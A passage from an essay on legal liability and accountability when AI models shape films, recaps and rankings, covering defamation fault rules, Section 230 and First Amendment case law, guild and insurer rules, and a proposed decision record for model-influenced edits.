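Negligence is the easiest to adapt, because a court can examine how the company designed, tested and monitored the program without asking what anyone thought of a particular sentence. One way to judge a precaution comes from Learned Hand, an American judge, who suggested in 1947 that someone is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

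B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the service generates two million recaps a year, and one in 100,000 defames a real person, costing the victim $50,000 on average. That comes to 20 victims and $1m of harm. A filter that blocks criminal accusations against real people costs $300,000 and prevents 80% of the harm, or $800,000, so it would be careless not to install it. Paying people to check every recap at $2 each would cost $4m, more than the total harm.

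A service that installed the filter would have taken reasonable care, and the four people it still defamed each year would get nothing. Under strict liability it would pay them $200,000. It would have the same reason to install the filter, but the company that profits from the recaps would bear the cost of the remaining errors. Real cases are harder, because nobody knows these figures in advance. Quinn Emanuel expects developers to defend themselves by showing that their safeguards match the industry's, which is a low standard if the industry has barely started checking.

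Combining people's knowledge would help prove fault when each person knows only part of the truth. Suppose an engineer knows that the program invents crimes, a lawyer has the nurse's letter and a manager knows that the recap will run again tomorrow. American courts have sometimes combined such knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals, and approved the idea that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew.

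*Sullivan* doesn't allow courts to find actual malice by combining knowledge scattered across a company's staff and files. A sensible argument for this rule is that a newspaper with good archives would otherwise be more exposed to liability than one that threw everything away. Combining harmless pieces of knowledge can also attribute to a company a guilty state of mind that nobody in it had. These objections are weaker once the company has received a complaint identifying a specific falsehood, because it doesn't have to search its archives to find the problem.

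Strict liability has a long history in defamation. In 1908 a British newspaper, the Sunday Chronicle, ran a comic sketch about a churchwarden named Artemus Jones enjoying himself in Dieppe with a woman who wasn't his wife. The newspaper said it had made him up. A real barrister named Artemus Jones sued, and people who knew him testified that they thought the sketch was about him. He won £1,750, and the House of Lords upheld the award in 1909. A model that invented a crooked nurse and happened to give her a real nurse's name could cause the same kind of harm.

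English law has since added defences, and Sweden's responsible editor already answers for films on a similar basis. In the United States, however, the Supreme Court ruled in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states can't impose liability for defamation without some fault, at least when the subject is of public concern. The court worried that publishers would withhold true statements for fear of making a false one. A streaming service under strict liability might stop making dramas about real hospitals, though it could instead just stop publishing generated recaps that no one has read.

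### The EU's directive on defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is a strict liability law that covers software, including AI systems. It lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026.

The directive will be of little use to the nurse because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not damage to a reputation. Under the directive, information is also not a product, so the rules don't apply to the content of digital files such as media files and e-books. They would cover a faulty program that made a television catch fire, but not a film that the same program had filled with false accusations.

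The EU's Court of Justice had already made a similar distinction under the previous directive, ruling in 2021 that bad advice in a newspaper didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The Austrian Kronen Zeitung had recommended treating rheumatic pain with grated horseradish and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction.

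A recap that a model writes on request is harder to classify than a newspaper, because the program is a product even if its text is not. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm. If the false accusation caused the nurse such harm, she could argue that a program that produces false accusations is defective, and the supplier would reply that only information harmed her.

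## Claiming the choice as speech while disowning the content

If a viewer had made the recap that accused the nurse and uploaded it to a video platform, an American court would probably dismiss the nurse's case against the platform without asking whether its staff had been careless. Federal law protects online companies from most claims over what their users post, and most appeals courts have extended that protection to posts that a company's own software recommended.

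Platforms tell courts that choosing and ranking posts is their own speech, and that the First Amendment therefore stops governments from interfering with it. When a highly ranked video hurts someone, the same platforms can deny being the speaker. Both positions may be legally correct. It is harder for a streaming service to take both, because it makes or chooses most of what it shows.

### What Section 230 protects

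Under *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996), U.S. courts may not treat an "interactive computer service", which includes websites and apps, as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, divided this rule into three conditions. The defendant must run or use such a service, the claim must treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information must come from another provider.

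Congress passed Section 230 in response to a 1995 New York ruling that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's message accusing the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it had screened its message boards for offensive language. This gave online services a reason not to screen at all, which Section 230 removed.

A studio's own productions fail the third condition. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of that information. A studio that develops a series, sends notes on the scripts and approves the final cut is at least partly responsible for creating it. Netflix staff wrote notes on Linda Fairstein's character in *When They See Us*, so the company could hardly have claimed that the series was information provided by someone else. A cinema release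 also fails the first condition, because a cinema isn't an online service.

A streaming service that buys a finished film has a better argument, because another company provided the film. But the leading cases concern users' posts, and it is unclear how far a court would extend them to a film the service had watched, chosen and paid for.

### The right to choose

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms could remove, rank or label posts, because supporters believed the platforms were silencing conservatives. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not worked out everything the laws covered.

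Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion also gave those courts some guidance. Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage combine other people's posts, she wrote, but "the larger offering is the platform's". When a platform uses its published standards to decide what appears there, it makes the same kind of choice as a newspaper editor, and a state can't override that choice to get a better balance of opinions. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed only with the result, called this guidance nonbinding.

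The Texas law exempted sites that mainly offer entertainment "preselected by the provider", so it didn't apply to services like Netflix. Kagan's reasoning would probably protect them anyway, because a streaming service picks every title in its catalogue and so resembles a newspaper more than Facebook does.

Both laws also made platforms answerable to users by requiring them to give reasons for removing their posts. One appeals court thought that explaining millions of decisions a day would discourage platforms from making them. Another thought the platforms only had to expand the complaint systems they already ran. Alito pointed out that many platforms give similar explanations in Europe under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Supreme Court left the lower courts to decide whether the requirement was too burdensome.

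A law requiring studios to explain why a model rejected a script would face the same objection. Even if the law survived, it might not achieve much. Texas said a brief computer-generated notice would satisfy its own law, and under a similar standard a studio could tell a writer only that her script had scored 45.

### Barrett's question

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Kagan's opinion but doubted that it would cover every algorithm. In her first example, people decide to remove posts promoting a particular candidate and write an algorithm to find and delete them. The First Amendment protects that decision even if nobody checks each deletion, because the algorithm carries out their choice.

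Her next example was an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. Kagan had set such feeds aside in a footnote, and Barrett thought the law might treat them differently. Finally, she imagined platform owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let a language model determine what is hateful. She asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice in that case. She didn't answer, but said that technology might weaken the connection between what a platform removes and anyone's right to decide which ideas deserve expression.

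A streaming service could give its ranking program instructions of all three kinds. If staff tell it to put dramas about medical scandals first, the order expresses their choice. If they tell it to maximise viewing and those dramas come top, they have chosen a commercial goal and may have no opinion about medical scandals. If they ask a language model to promote "important" films, they have expressed a wish to promote importance but left the model to determine what counts as important.

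Alito had stronger doubts. He wrote that platforms rank posts by factors they "have not revealed and may not even know", and asked whether a decision a model's programmers don't understand is as expressive as a person's. He also argued that a platform that hands all its curation to others can hardly claim the result expresses its own views. He was writing about Reddit, where users do much of the moderating. The same point would apply to a service that let a vendor's model arrange its catalogue.

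These doubts make the black-box defence risky. If a service tells the public that nobody chose its ranking, a court has a reason to think there is no speech to protect. If it tells the court that its staff chose the ranking, it strengthens its claim to protection but also identifies who ought to explain the ranking. The risk is smaller for a finished film, which counts as expression however the studio made it.

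### Whether a model's words are speech

Barrett's question soon came up in a case about a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on the company's app. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, partly because users have a right to receive speech.

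In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights. But she cited Barrett's concurrence and said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. In her view, the company hadn't explained why words that a language model strings together should qualify. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case won't resolve the question.

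Conway did not rule that a model's output can never be speech, and a recap differs from a private conversation because the service publishes it to an audience. But Conway's doubt could still help the nurse, because the American rules that require her to prove fault come from the First Amendment. If a recap that nobody wrote or read isn't speech, those rules might not protect the service, and she could win without proving what anyone knew.

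### When a recommendation becomes the platform's speech

In *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024), the Third Circuit relied on *Moody* to deny TikTok immunity under Section 230. TikTok's algorithm had recommended a video of the "Blackout Challenge", a dangerous stunt, to ten-year-old Nylah Anderson, who died copying it. Her mother sued. The court reasoned that a curated feed is the platform's own speech under *Moody*, and that Section 230 protects platforms only from claims about other people's speech, so it didn't cover TikTok's recommendation.

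The ruling has limits. TikTok conceded that its algorithm was like the ones in *Moody*, so the court didn't consider a program that responds only to users' behaviour. It added that TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's videos if Nylah had found the video by searching. The court let her mother try to prove her case, but didn't find TikTok liable for Nylah's death.

Six months later, in *M.P. v. Meta*, the Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result. Dylann Roof murdered nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015. The daughter of one victim, the Reverend Clementa Pinckney, sued Meta, alleging that Facebook's algorithm had directed Roof towards white supremacist content. The court equated sorting and promoting posts with "traditional editorial functions", however profitable the sorting might be (Walker, 2026). In *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For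 Now)*, the law professor Goldman quotes a passage comparing Facebook with newspaper editors, who also choose front-page stories to attract readers and remain publishers when they do.

Both courts therefore considered ranking an editorial activity. The Third Circuit concluded that it makes the platform a speaker in its own right. The Fourth Circuit saw it as what publishers do, and Section 230 bars claims that treat a platform as the publisher of other people's posts. Judge Allison Jones Rushing dissented in part. According to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Claims Against Meta Over South Carolina Mass Shooting*, she thought that advising a user to join a group was Facebook's own speech. The case might have failed even if the court had adopted her view, because, as Meta (2025) told the Supreme Court, the court also held that the complaint failed under South Carolina law.

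A New York appeals court went further in *Patterson v. Meta*. Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect Social* (2025) reports that the judges split, with the majority holding that recommendations are protected both as publishing activity under Section 230 and as editorial decisions under the First Amendment.

In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed a claim by Rohingya refugees seeking at least $150bn from Meta. They alleged that Facebook had promoted hateful posts in Myanmar because angry users stay longer. The court said its earlier decisions required it to dismiss the claim, since "matching users with content is publishing conduct". But all three judges thought those decisions had read Section 230 too broadly. Judge Marsha Berzon would have limited "publisher" to activities such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter content, according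 to the Daily Journal's *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*. She urged the full court to reconsider.

Other plaintiffs have had more success by attacking a product's design. Goldman (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* that this changes only the claim's label, because designing a feed is an editorial decision. A Massachusetts court disagreed in 2026 and refused Meta immunity from claims that Instagram's features harm children, as Mondaq's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* reports.

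In August 2026 another Ninth Circuit panel held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and doesn't protect a company from being sued (Daily Journal's *9th Circuit rejects Meta, TikTok bid for immediate appeal*). EFF, a digital rights group, warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that small services will have to pay for long cases they should win. The ruling also makes it more likely that a platform will have to hand over internal documents about how its program works before a court decides whether it is immune.

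### Must whoever claims the choice answer for it?

Justice Clarence Thomas complained in 2024 that platforms claim to be "fully responsible for their websites when it results in constitutional protections" and disclaim responsibility when it could lead to liability. His complaint rests on an argument about consistency:

1. A company says that its ranking of other people's work is its own expression.
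2. Whoever expresses something is its speaker.
3. Speakers answer for the harm their speech does.
4. So the company answers for the harm done by the work it ranks.

The first premise doesn't hold for every ranking. The refugees alleged only that Meta's program promoted whatever drew a reaction, not that Meta preferred hateful posts. A feed like that may fall within Kagan's footnote. If the feed isn't the company's expression, the reasoning in *Anderson* gives no ground for removing immunity. A company that didn't care what it promoted could then be better off than one that applied standards.

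The second premise also doesn't establish the conclusion. The editors of a poetry anthology, to use Alito's example, express a view about which poems deserve attention, but they don't assert what each poem says. This is Calvert's main reply to *Anderson* in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* (2026). He argues that the right to arrange other people's content doesn't turn any of it into the platform's own speech, and that the Constitution and the statute are "two different realms of law".

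That reply is weaker than it seems, because publishers have long been liable for things other people wrote. Outsiders wrote the advertisement in *Sullivan*, and the New York Times won because of the rules on fault, without having to disown the advertisement. A print publisher can therefore claim an editorial choice as protected speech and still be liable for the content.

Online platforms differ because Congress made an exception for them. The Prodigy court had used much the same reasoning as the consistency argument, holding a company responsible for the messages on its boards because it controlled them. Congress rejected that reasoning, so it is hard to read Section 230 as withdrawing protection from a company because it made editorial choices. A company can also need both protections because they serve different purposes. The First Amendment keeps the state from rearranging what a private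 company publishes, while Section 230 keeps lawsuits from making it too risky to host and moderate millions of strangers' posts.

Goldman (2024) objects in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* that every service curates everything it hosts, so *Anderson* would leave no immunity. This is somewhat overstated, given what the Third Circuit said about searches, but it shows the danger of making immunity depend on whether a company exercised judgment.

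Judge Paul Matey took a better approach in his separate opinion in *Anderson*. He thought Section 230 protected TikTok for hosting the videos, but not for recommending ones it knew could be harmful. This reading bases liability on what the company did and knew, and it doesn't reward indifference. McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, likewise accepts the outcome without deriving it from the First Amendment.

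A platform that lost Section 230's protection could still defend itself under the First Amendment. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a trade-off in which content that is more the platform's own loses the statute's protection but gains First Amendment protection. Brannon and Holmes (2024), in *Section 230*, an overview for Congress, expect the First Amendment to protect platforms less than the statute does.

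The consistency argument supports answerability better than it supports liability. A company that has told a court its ranking expresses its own judgment can no longer tell the public that nobody made a judgment, though it may still have a legal right to keep its reasons private.

### A series, its recap and its ranking

Suppose an American streaming service commissions the hospital drama as a series, publishes an AI-written recap and uses a program to rank the series on members' screens. The service also hosts videos that viewers make about the show.

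| What members see | Can the service use Section 230? | Does the First Amendment protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The series | No, the service helped create it | Yes |
| The recap | Probably not, its own program wrote the words | Unsettled after *Garcia* |
| The ranking of the series | No, the service is ranking its own content | Probably, if the service's standards shape the order |
| A viewer's video that the service recommends | Yes in the Fourth and Ninth Circuits, perhaps not in the Third | Probably, as a choice of what to show |

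The service might argue that the recap only condenses the series. Section 230 mentions software that can "analyze, or digest content", but as part of defining a type of company, and the series is the service's own anyway. If the service had only licensed the series, the argument would be stronger for a recap that quoted the dialogue accurately. It would fail if the accusation against the nurse appeared in no episode, because nobody else would have provided it.

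The ranking is harder to challenge. If the series defames the nurse, she can sue over the series, but its position on the screen mainly affects how many people see it. In 2022 a federal judge in California dismissed a bereaved family's lawsuit over *13 Reasons Why*, a Netflix drama about a teenager's suicide. The family said they were suing over how Netflix recommended the series to vulnerable children, but the judge wouldn't separate the recommendations from the content.

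The patients' group can't sue over the gentler ending, but it might still object that the service promotes the drama above a documentary about real cover-ups. If a state ordered the service to reverse that ranking, the state would probably lose under *Moody*. But to defeat the order, the service would have to argue that the ranking was its own editorial judgment, and the patients' group could then ask who made that judgment.

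## How productions can record who decided

People inside a production can often answer the patients' group's question already. Unions, insurers and commissioning companies have rules about who may decide what on a film, and some require that person's name in writing. But the rules are private arrangements, so outsiders rarely see the names. The newer rules also mostly cover models that generate material, rather than models that judge it.

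### Final cut

Final cut is the power to decide which version of a film the public sees. The Directors Guild of America (DGA) hasn't won that power for all its members, but its *Basic Agreement of 2020* (2020) requires the director's deal memo to name the individual with final cutting authority. A studio therefore can't name a committee or a computer program instead. If the named person leaves, the company must name a successor of equivalent rank or let the director choose one from three candidates.

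The director also has a right to be kept informed. According to the DGA's *Summary Features*, a guide to the 2023 agreement, a producer must consult her before making any creative decision about a film and consider her advice in good faith. She must also have the chance to direct the extra scenes if the studio wants a new ending, and to make the cuts if it wants a milder rating, as with the PG-13 hospital drama.

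These rules apply whatever the source of a change, so they cover a new ending that a model recommended. But they don't clearly require the studio to tell the director about the model. The guild requires five days' notice of every preview of a cinema film, so the director can watch with the audience and see what it dislikes. The guide mentions no such notice for a program that predicts the audience's reaction.

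The guild's AI terms don't fill this gap. They require a director to be a person, and they bar a studio from using generative AI on a film's creative elements without consulting her. A 2026 change gives her the same authority over computer-generated scenes as over filmed ones, which the DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026) sums up as "footage is footage". These terms cover AI that produces content, but not AI that forecasts revenue. The director's rights also begin only when the studio hires her, so they don't apply to scripts that a filter has already rejected.

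### Writers' credits and AI terms

A writing credit names a film's writers but doesn't show who asked for the ending. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the screenwriters' union, settles credit disputes by comparing what each writer contributed, and that comparison doesn't include the executive who ordered a change.

The guild's 2023 agreement, WGA (2023), also keeps models out of the credits by stating that AI is not a writer. If a studio asks a writer to rewrite a screenplay that a model generated, the studio must disclose that a model generated it and pay her as the first writer. The model's version doesn't count as source material when the guild determines her credit. This protects her pay, but the audience will see her name on a story whose plot she may not have chosen.

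Whether the agreement covers a model that judges scripts depends on what the model produces. The agreement's definition of generative AI excludes older technologies that perform "operational and analytical functions", which seems to include software that forecasts box office. Script coverage from a language model is harder to classify because it is generated text. The duty to disclose applies when a studio tells a writer to use such text as the basis for her script, and the agreement's examples are a screenplay and a story. The WGA's guidance, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the duty more broadly, as covering any AI-generated material that a company gives a writer. Under that description, a studio would have to disclose notes it copied from a chatbot, but an executive who put the same notes in her own words could probably avoid the duty.

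The agreement also bars studios from requiring writers to use a program that writes scripts, but lets them require one that doesn't generate written material, such as a plagiarism detector. So a studio could apparently require writers to run each draft through a program that returns only a score.

The 2026 agreement, WGA (2026), runs until May 2030 and does not change these definitions. It entitles the guild to meet with each company at least twice a year about the company's use of generative AI in development and production. The guild could ask about AI coverage at these meetings, although confidentiality agreements may stop it from sharing the answers.

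A less noticed change, described in the guild's summary of the deal (WGA, 2026), may help more. Companies agree to instruct producers of cinema films that only the individual named in a writer's contract can request rewrites or accept delivery of a script. WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* (2026) explains that the aim was to stop producers from demanding unpaid drafts. But the rule also lets a writer who receives an odd note find out whether a person with authority endorses it, whatever program produced it.

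### Suppliers and insurers

Netflix published rules on generative AI for its production partners in August 2025, after using the technology for a collapsing building in the series *The Eternaut* (Kidscreen, *Netflix releases guidelines for using generative AI in content production*, 2025). Partners must tell their Netflix contact about any planned use. They need written approval if the output will appear in the finished work or involves an actor's likeness, personal data or someone else's intellectual property. Netflix gives the example of a second killer doll for *Squid Game*, which a partner can't generate without written approval because it is so central to the story (TV Technology, *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*). Such cases should therefore leave a written record of who approved the use.

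The rules only incidentally cover models that judge content. Partners need explicit approval to put Netflix's unreleased scripts into an AI tool, so a producer who wanted a chatbot's coverage of one would have to ask first. This requirement is meant to keep the script confidential, and the approval needn't record what the producer did with the coverage. The guidance also applies only to partners, not to Netflix's own executives or the program that chooses its posters.

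Errors-and-omissions insurance covers a production against claims such as defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement, and distributors usually won't release a film without it. Before covering a film, an insurer normally expects a lawyer to clear it by reading the script, checking that the production has the rights it needs and looking for anything that might lead to a claim. For a drama about real events, the lawyer may ask for an annotated script, in which the writers give a source for each scene that involves a real person.

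Clearance treats a scene the same whether a writer thought of it or a model suggested or preferred it, so it is a good safeguard against some errors. An honest annotator would have had no source to cite for the DNA-test scene in *When They See Us*, which one of the series' writers admitted was invented. But an annotated script shows where a fact came from, not why the makers wanted the scene. The gentler ending of the hospital drama would have passed easily because the chief executive was fictional and there was no one to sue.

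### Where companies say responsibility lies

Companies that use AI tend to describe responsibility in general terms. Albert Cheng of Amazon MGM Studios told the Los Angeles Times in 2026 that AI is "just a technology, it can't make decisions", and that people "are still responsible for the output". This rejects the black-box defence, but Cheng didn't say which people were responsible. An Amazon series might involve a filmmaker, the engineers who built the toolkit and the executives who picked the project.

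Jamie Byrne, president of Promise, a company that brings generative AI into other companies' productions, told a symposium that each client has its own guidelines on which models Promise may use and what protections apply. "It comes down to a risk appetite," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times. It is understandable that clients set these rules, since they bear much of the risk. But the same supplier could keep careful records for one film and hardly any for the next, and viewers would be unable to tell which film had the careful records.

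In TheWrap, Tobias Queisser proposes that an executive "own" how the studio makes decisions. This person would work out which questions the studio most needs answered, choose the tools to answer them and make sure that staff use those tools. Queisser wants someone from the business side, so he rules out the chief technology officer and the chief AI officer.

Such a person could answer for a pattern across a studio's films, like a run of happy endings that one program favoured. But Queisser sells forecasting tools, and his executive's main task would be to get people to use them, which leaves little reason to find out whether colleagues are deferring to the forecasts. The patients' group would still need to talk to whoever ordered the new ending, since the executive may never have heard of it.

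### The summer reading list

Errors can reach print when several companies handle the same material and each leaves the checking to another. For example, on 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times carried *Heat Index*, a 64-page supplement that recommended 15 books for the summer. Ten of the books didn't exist, but the list described their plots and attributed them to real novelists, including Isabel Allende and Andy Weir.

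Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had used AI to compile the list and hadn't checked the result. He supplied it to King Features, a Hearst-owned syndicate that sold the supplement to newspapers. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the supplement. The Sun-Times printed it without a review by its editorial staff, and the pages didn't say that an outside company had produced them.

The AI did part of an editor's job, because it picked the books as well as inventing them. The model's opacity played no part in the failure, since anyone could have looked up ten titles in a library catalogue without knowing how the model worked.

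Buscaglia told the technology site 404 Media that the mistake was entirely his. King Features said he had broken its policy on AI, and stopped working with him. The Sun-Times first said that its newsroom had neither created nor approved the supplement. That was accurate, but readers had bought the supplement as part of the Sun-Times. Melissa Bell, the chief executive of the paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, later apologised and wrote that people had made choices at every step. The paper told subscribers it wouldn't charge them for the edition, and said it would tighten its rules on outside material.

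Buscaglia could easily have prevented the error, so it is fair that he answered for it. But King Features had a rule against using AI and apparently no check that would catch a freelancer who ignored it. Netflix's rules could fail in the same way. The copyright lawyer Mark Lezama says in Knobbe Martens' *Mark Lezama Discusses Netflix’s AI Content Policy with World Trademark Review* that their effect will depend on whether partners comply.

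Asking contributors if they used AI may not help much. The producer Lori McCreary, quoted by AI Magazine (2026), says that this "isn't even the right question anymore" because ordinary writing software has so much AI built in. She wants contracts to cover how people used it. For the reading list, it would have been enough to ask who had confirmed that the books existed.

### A record of one changed ending

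A studio could put similar questions to itself whenever it changes a work after consulting a model. Suppose that the hospital drama is a six-part series, loosely based on a real case. The studio is again choosing between the writer's ending and the gentler one with the confession, in which the nurse now also admits that she altered a patient's chart. A model's report favours the gentler ending. The head of drama orders it, and the studio fills in a one-page decision record:

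| Entry | What it says | What it lets people ask |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Which ending will more subscribers watch to the end? | A critic: did anyone ask how each ending portrays hospitals? |
| Model and version | The vendor's program, version 4.2, run on 3 March with standard settings | A court's expert: what happens if we run it again with one detail changed? |
| Output | New ending 78%, old ending 71%, each give or take 5 points | A critic: is that gap large enough to matter? |
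| Who read the script | The head of drama and the director read both versions; her boss read only the report | A court: who knew what the episode said about the nurse? |
| Reason adopted | "After five episodes, her courage has to achieve something" | A critic: why does that require the hospital to confess? |
| Dissent | The writer: "The real nurse never altered a chart" | A court: what did you do when you read this? |
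| Who signed | The head of drama, who has final cutting authority | A regulator: could she have refused, and did she have time to? |

The record lists the reason for a decision separately from the algorithm's output. If the head of drama has no reason of her own, she should write "it scored higher". That entry would be embarrassing but accurate, and it would show the studio where it was deferring to the algorithm.

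Keeping the whole output also lets other people check her reading of it. The gap between the endings is seven points. If the errors in the two forecasts are independent, the margin of error on the gap is larger than the margin on either forecast:

√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 points

So the model may not have found a real difference. The comparison would be more reliable if both forecasts tended to err in the same direction. That is plausible for two versions of one series, but someone would have to ask the vendor.

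The people named in the record should write their own entries before the reshoot. A writer's dissent would be worth much less if the head of drama summarised it. The director has some protection if she objects, because the DGA's agreement forbids studios from retaliating against directors who assert their creative rights.

A filter needs a different kind of record, since nobody can write a page about each of 950 rejected scripts. The studio could instead record who set the cut-off and why, and have someone read a random sample of the rejects. The sample has to be fairly large. If a reader finds nothing worth making in 30 scripts, the highest plausible share of good scripts is 3 divided by 30, or 10%, by a common rule of thumb, so the pile could still contain as many as 95. If the reader found none in 100 scripts, that figure would fall below 30.

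The record would belong to the studio, and the patients' group would have no right to see it. A court could order the studio to hand it over if someone sued, and a regulator such as Ofcom could ask for it while investigating a complaint. A critic would see only what the studio chose to publish, which might be just the reason and the name of the person who signed.

### Lawsuits, delay and paperwork

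A studio's lawyers would probably be the first to object. In an American lawsuit each side can demand the other's relevant documents, and notes from Netflix's staff hurt the company in Linda Fairstein's case. The writer's dissent would be more damaging, because if the real nurse is recognisable and sues, it would show that the head of drama had been told the scene was false before she approved it. Under the actual malice rule, a studio can be better off without such records.

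But those notes existed without a formal record, and the writer's emails and the vendor's files would too. The record adds a moment when somebody has to read the objection. The head of drama can then cut the line about the chart. Cutting it costs little before the reshoot and removes the most dangerous part of the episode. The record can also help the studio if it shows that she checked the claim and had grounds to believe it.

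This doesn't fully answer the lawyers' objection, because some executives will read the dissent, go ahead anyway and lose in court as a result. That would hurt the studio, but hardly unfairly. The more likely danger is that studios will have lawyers write the records in the hope of keeping them confidential as legal advice, or that writers will voice their doubts only by phone. Insurers could discourage this by asking for the record as part of clearance. Even then, they would care only about those who can sue, such as the nurse, and not about the patients' group.

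The complaint that records slow down creative work is weaker if the studio records only decisions, not conversations. Twenty records for a series, at 15 minutes each, would take five hours. Recording every discussion would be far more intrusive, and people would stop suggesting half-formed ideas. The WGA already tells writers to refuse AI transcription of their pitch meetings, although its reason is that a transcript gives the company written material it hasn't paid for.

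The hardest objection to answer is that people would sign the record without thinking, as often happens when companies require human sign-off. The film business has one form that seems designed to avoid this. Directors of television episodes used to complain that scripts arrived too late for them to prepare. Under the DGA's 2020 agreement, the production manager signs a statement of the date the director received the script. If it was very late, the writer or executive producer must also sign and discuss a plan for finishing the episode. The guild follows up on missing statements, and once a series has used up its allowance of late scripts, the company pays at least $1,000 for each further day.

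Someone can check parts of the decision record, such as whether the studio saved the report, whether the version number is right and whether the person who signed is the one named in the director's deal memo. A union could insist on receiving a copy and charge the studio for missing ones. The reason given for the decision is harder to check, because an executive can ask a chatbot for a persuasive sentence about a nurse character's courage and sign it without having watched the episode. The director, who has to be consulted about the change anyway, is the person most likely to notice.
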